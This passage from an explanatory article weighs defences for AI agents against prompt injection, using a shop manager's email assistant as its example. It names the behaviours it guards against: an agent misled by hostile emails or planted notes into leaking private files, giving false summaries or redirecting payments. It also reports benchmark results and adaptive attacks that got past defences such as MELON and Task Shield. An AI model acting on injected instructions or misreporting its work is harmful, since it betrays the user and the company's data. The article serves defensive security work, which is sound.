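The manager's assistant has all three, so she has to give one up. She could let it read messages only from colleagues, but then it couldn't help with suppliers, and an intruder who took over a colleague's account could still write to it. Removing its access to private data would be hard because, even without the company's files, the inbox contains contracts, customers' complaints and links for resetting passwords. The most practical choice is probably to stop the assistant from sending anything. It could still read, search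 and write drafts, which she would send herself. She would lose automatic replies and anything else the assistant could have done without her.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram, which labels any combination of two properties "safe". That label is too generous, because an agent with no access to private data could still follow a hostile instruction to publish something embarrassing on the shop's website. An agent that can read everything but can't send anything out can still give the manager a false summary. Meta's stated aim is only to avoid the most serious consequences.

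A limit on what an agent can do "in any one session" may not be enough if the agent keeps notes between sessions, as many do. An instruction that enters the notes on Monday, when the assistant can't send anything, may take effect on Tuesday, when it can. The retailer would have to erase the notes or treat them as untrusted too.

### Temporary access and confirmation

An agent needs credentials, such as an access token, to open files and send mail. Often it gets the same rights as its user. Under the principle of least privilege, it would get a separate token for each task. For the price list, the token could allow the assistant to read only that file, for ten minutes. If a hostile email arrived during that time, the assistant couldn't use the token to open the customer list, and a stolen token would stop working within ten minutes.

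The token's narrow scope matters more than its short life. A prompt injection takes effect while the assistant is working and its token is still valid, so a ten-minute token for the whole drive would give little protection. As with network restrictions, the agent must not be able to change its own access. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Narrow tokens make open-ended searches difficult. The manager couldn't ask the assistant to find "that contract from last spring, wherever it is" without giving it access to many other files. Short-lived tokens also interrupt overnight jobs.

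Requiring confirmation lets a person stop an agent before it acts. Atlas is supposed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and OpenAI tells users to check any information before sharing it. It also recommends giving the agent specific instructions and staying logged out of websites when the task doesn't need an account.

Confirmation works only as well as the person can spot problems in what they are shown. The manager would immediately notice a letter of resignation, but she could easily miss one wrong digit in a supplier's bank account number. Willison also worries about approval fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests start agreeing to all of them. If the assistant asks the manager to confirm 40 emails a day and one a month is hostile, she will approve roughly 800 harmless messages for each one she needs to stop. If it asked only about new recipients,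 private attachments and payments, she would have far fewer decisions to make and more reason to read each one. The assistant still couldn't complete any action that requires confirmation while unattended.

### What the restrictions cost

Ji and colleagues tested several defences with the same model, GPT-4o, and the same three collections of attacks. They also measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The table shows some of the results, with time relative to an agent without any defence:

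| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 80.4% | 1.0 |
| LlamaFirewall: a second model looks for suspicious actions | 9.1% | 77.3% | 2.8 |
| Task Shield: models compare each action with the user's request | 0.4% | 83.5% | 3.5 |
| CaMeL | 4.8% | 59.8% | 3.5 |
| IsolateGPT: separate models carry out a fixed plan | 0.1% | 37.1% | 2.7 |
| Progent: hand-written rules for each tool | 0.0% | 72.2% | 0.8 |

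Task Shield stopped more attacks than CaMeL and did not reduce usefulness, but this comparison may understate how well CaMeL can protect an agent. Ji and colleagues switched off all parts of the defences that need manual configuration. For CaMeL this probably removed the rules about who may receive what, which it relies on to deal with a changed address. Most of CaMeL's failures also came from a collection in which the attacker supplies tools that resemble legitimate ones. On AgentDojo, a collection closer to the manager's situation, attacks against CaMeL succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent with no defence.

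Task Shield's result needs a larger correction because the attacks were fixed templates. Task Shield uses language models to judge whether an action is legitimate, so an attacker can try to mislead those models too. When Ji and colleagues wrote attacks aimed at the judges, the success rate against Task Shield rose from 2.1 to 5.4 per cent. In their main test, a similar defence called MELON let through 2.7 per cent of attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 76 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked, although they used a different model. They tested twelve defences but not CaMeL, which five of the researchers had helped to design, so a comparably thorough attack on CaMeL by outsiders would be valuable. Task Shield also used about 60 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which would be expensive for a busy company.

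Progent got its perfect score with rules written by people who knew a lot about the tasks and attacks in advance. When a language model wrote the rules instead, 4.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. In one failure, the generated rules let the assistant pay a bill but didn't restrict who could receive the money.

CaMeL's loss of usefulness varies widely around its average, depending on the kind of work. It completed 72.5 per cent of office tasks and 25 per cent of travel bookings, while the undefended agent completed 75 per cent and 70 per cent. An assistant that plans a trip has to compare hotels, notice that one is full and try another, and a program fixed in advance handles this badly. The manager might hardly notice the restriction on her email, but a travel agency would find it unacceptable.

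These results may be out of date, because GPT-4o is an old model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. Better planning should help with tasks that CaMeL currently gets wrong, but it can't help when the necessary information is in an email that the planner isn't allowed to read. Speed is a separate problem, and *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters and prompts.

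### Defences that revise themselves

Writing good rules takes skilled labour, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe HARD, a system that attacks an agent, collects the runs that went wrong and gives them to a language model, which revises either the agent's security instructions or the rules that block its actions. The cycle then repeats, with the agent's own model left unchanged.

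When hostile instructions were placed in material the agent read, HARD reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 20.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent (the paper's text gives 1.0). With the best of three hand-made defences, 19.2 per cent succeeded. With HARD, the agent completed 95 per cent of ordinary tasks when it was not under attack, about the same as before.

During an attack, the agent completed the user's task less often with HARD (17.8 per cent of cases) than without it (24.2 per cent). When HARD had revised only the instructions, the figure was 6.7 per cent. In the example, the customer list would be safe, but the manager often wouldn't get her summary. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt her work could do so by sending hostile emails. But when the hostile text was in the agent's stored notes, HARD raised the completion rate from 57.8 to 85.9 per cent. When GPT-5.5 made the revisions,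 however, the rate fell to 7.2 per cent because the revised defence was far too strict.

HARD's advantage also shrank when attackers adapted. Against attackers who kept rewriting their requests, it reduced the attack success rate only from 36.1 to 26.5 per cent, while the best hand-made defence reduced it to 30.1. HARD did better against attacks spread over several requests, with a success rate of 12.1 per cent compared with 30.9. In both tests the attacker was the agent's own user. Ruan and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker who could only send emails, so nobody knows how well HARD would work against the attack that worries the manager most.

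### Usefulness and the case for both

People buy general-purpose agents because they don't want to specify every task beforehand. A browser agent has to look at a page before it can decide where to click, so a design that prevents this rules out most of the agent's uses. OpenAI acknowledges that the generality of such agents makes them useful but also widens the risk, and it hopes that people will eventually trust an agent as they would a capable, security-aware colleague. For an agent meant to fill that role, a fall from 80 to 60 per cent of tasks completed is a serious loss.

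Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues that proposes strict designs, which deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers consider the added security worth the loss of capability. Their view is easier to accept for an assistant that can make payments than for one that recommends films.

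The two responses also cover different failures, which is a better reason to use both than a general preference for more layers. A rule that prevents the assistant from sending private files works however badly the model is misled, so it can guarantee that the customer list stays private, which the model's own resistance to hostile text can't. But no such rule can stop the model from giving a false summary, and only a model that resists hostile text can help with that.

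When training and a restriction both apply to the same attack, training reduces how often the restriction has to work. Suppose 1,000 hostile emails reach the manager's assistant in a year, and asking the manager for confirmation stops nine in ten of the messages it wrongly tries to send. If the model follows 20 per cent of the hostile emails, 20 attacks succeed, and training that reduces the rate to 1 per cent cuts this to one. The real benefit is likely to be smaller because the failures aren't independent. An email that looks ordinary enough to mislead the model may also produce a confirmation request that looks ordinary to the manager.

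OpenAI already combines the two approaches, pairing monitoring and training with sandboxes and confirmations. The retailer could divide the work by how much harm a mistake would do. The assistant could summarise mail unattended if it couldn't send anything. It could reply to known suppliers under rules like CaMeL's, and ask the manager before writing to a new address or attaching a private file. For payments, the manager should get the bank details from the company's own records, because a confirmation screen may only show the details the attacker supplied.
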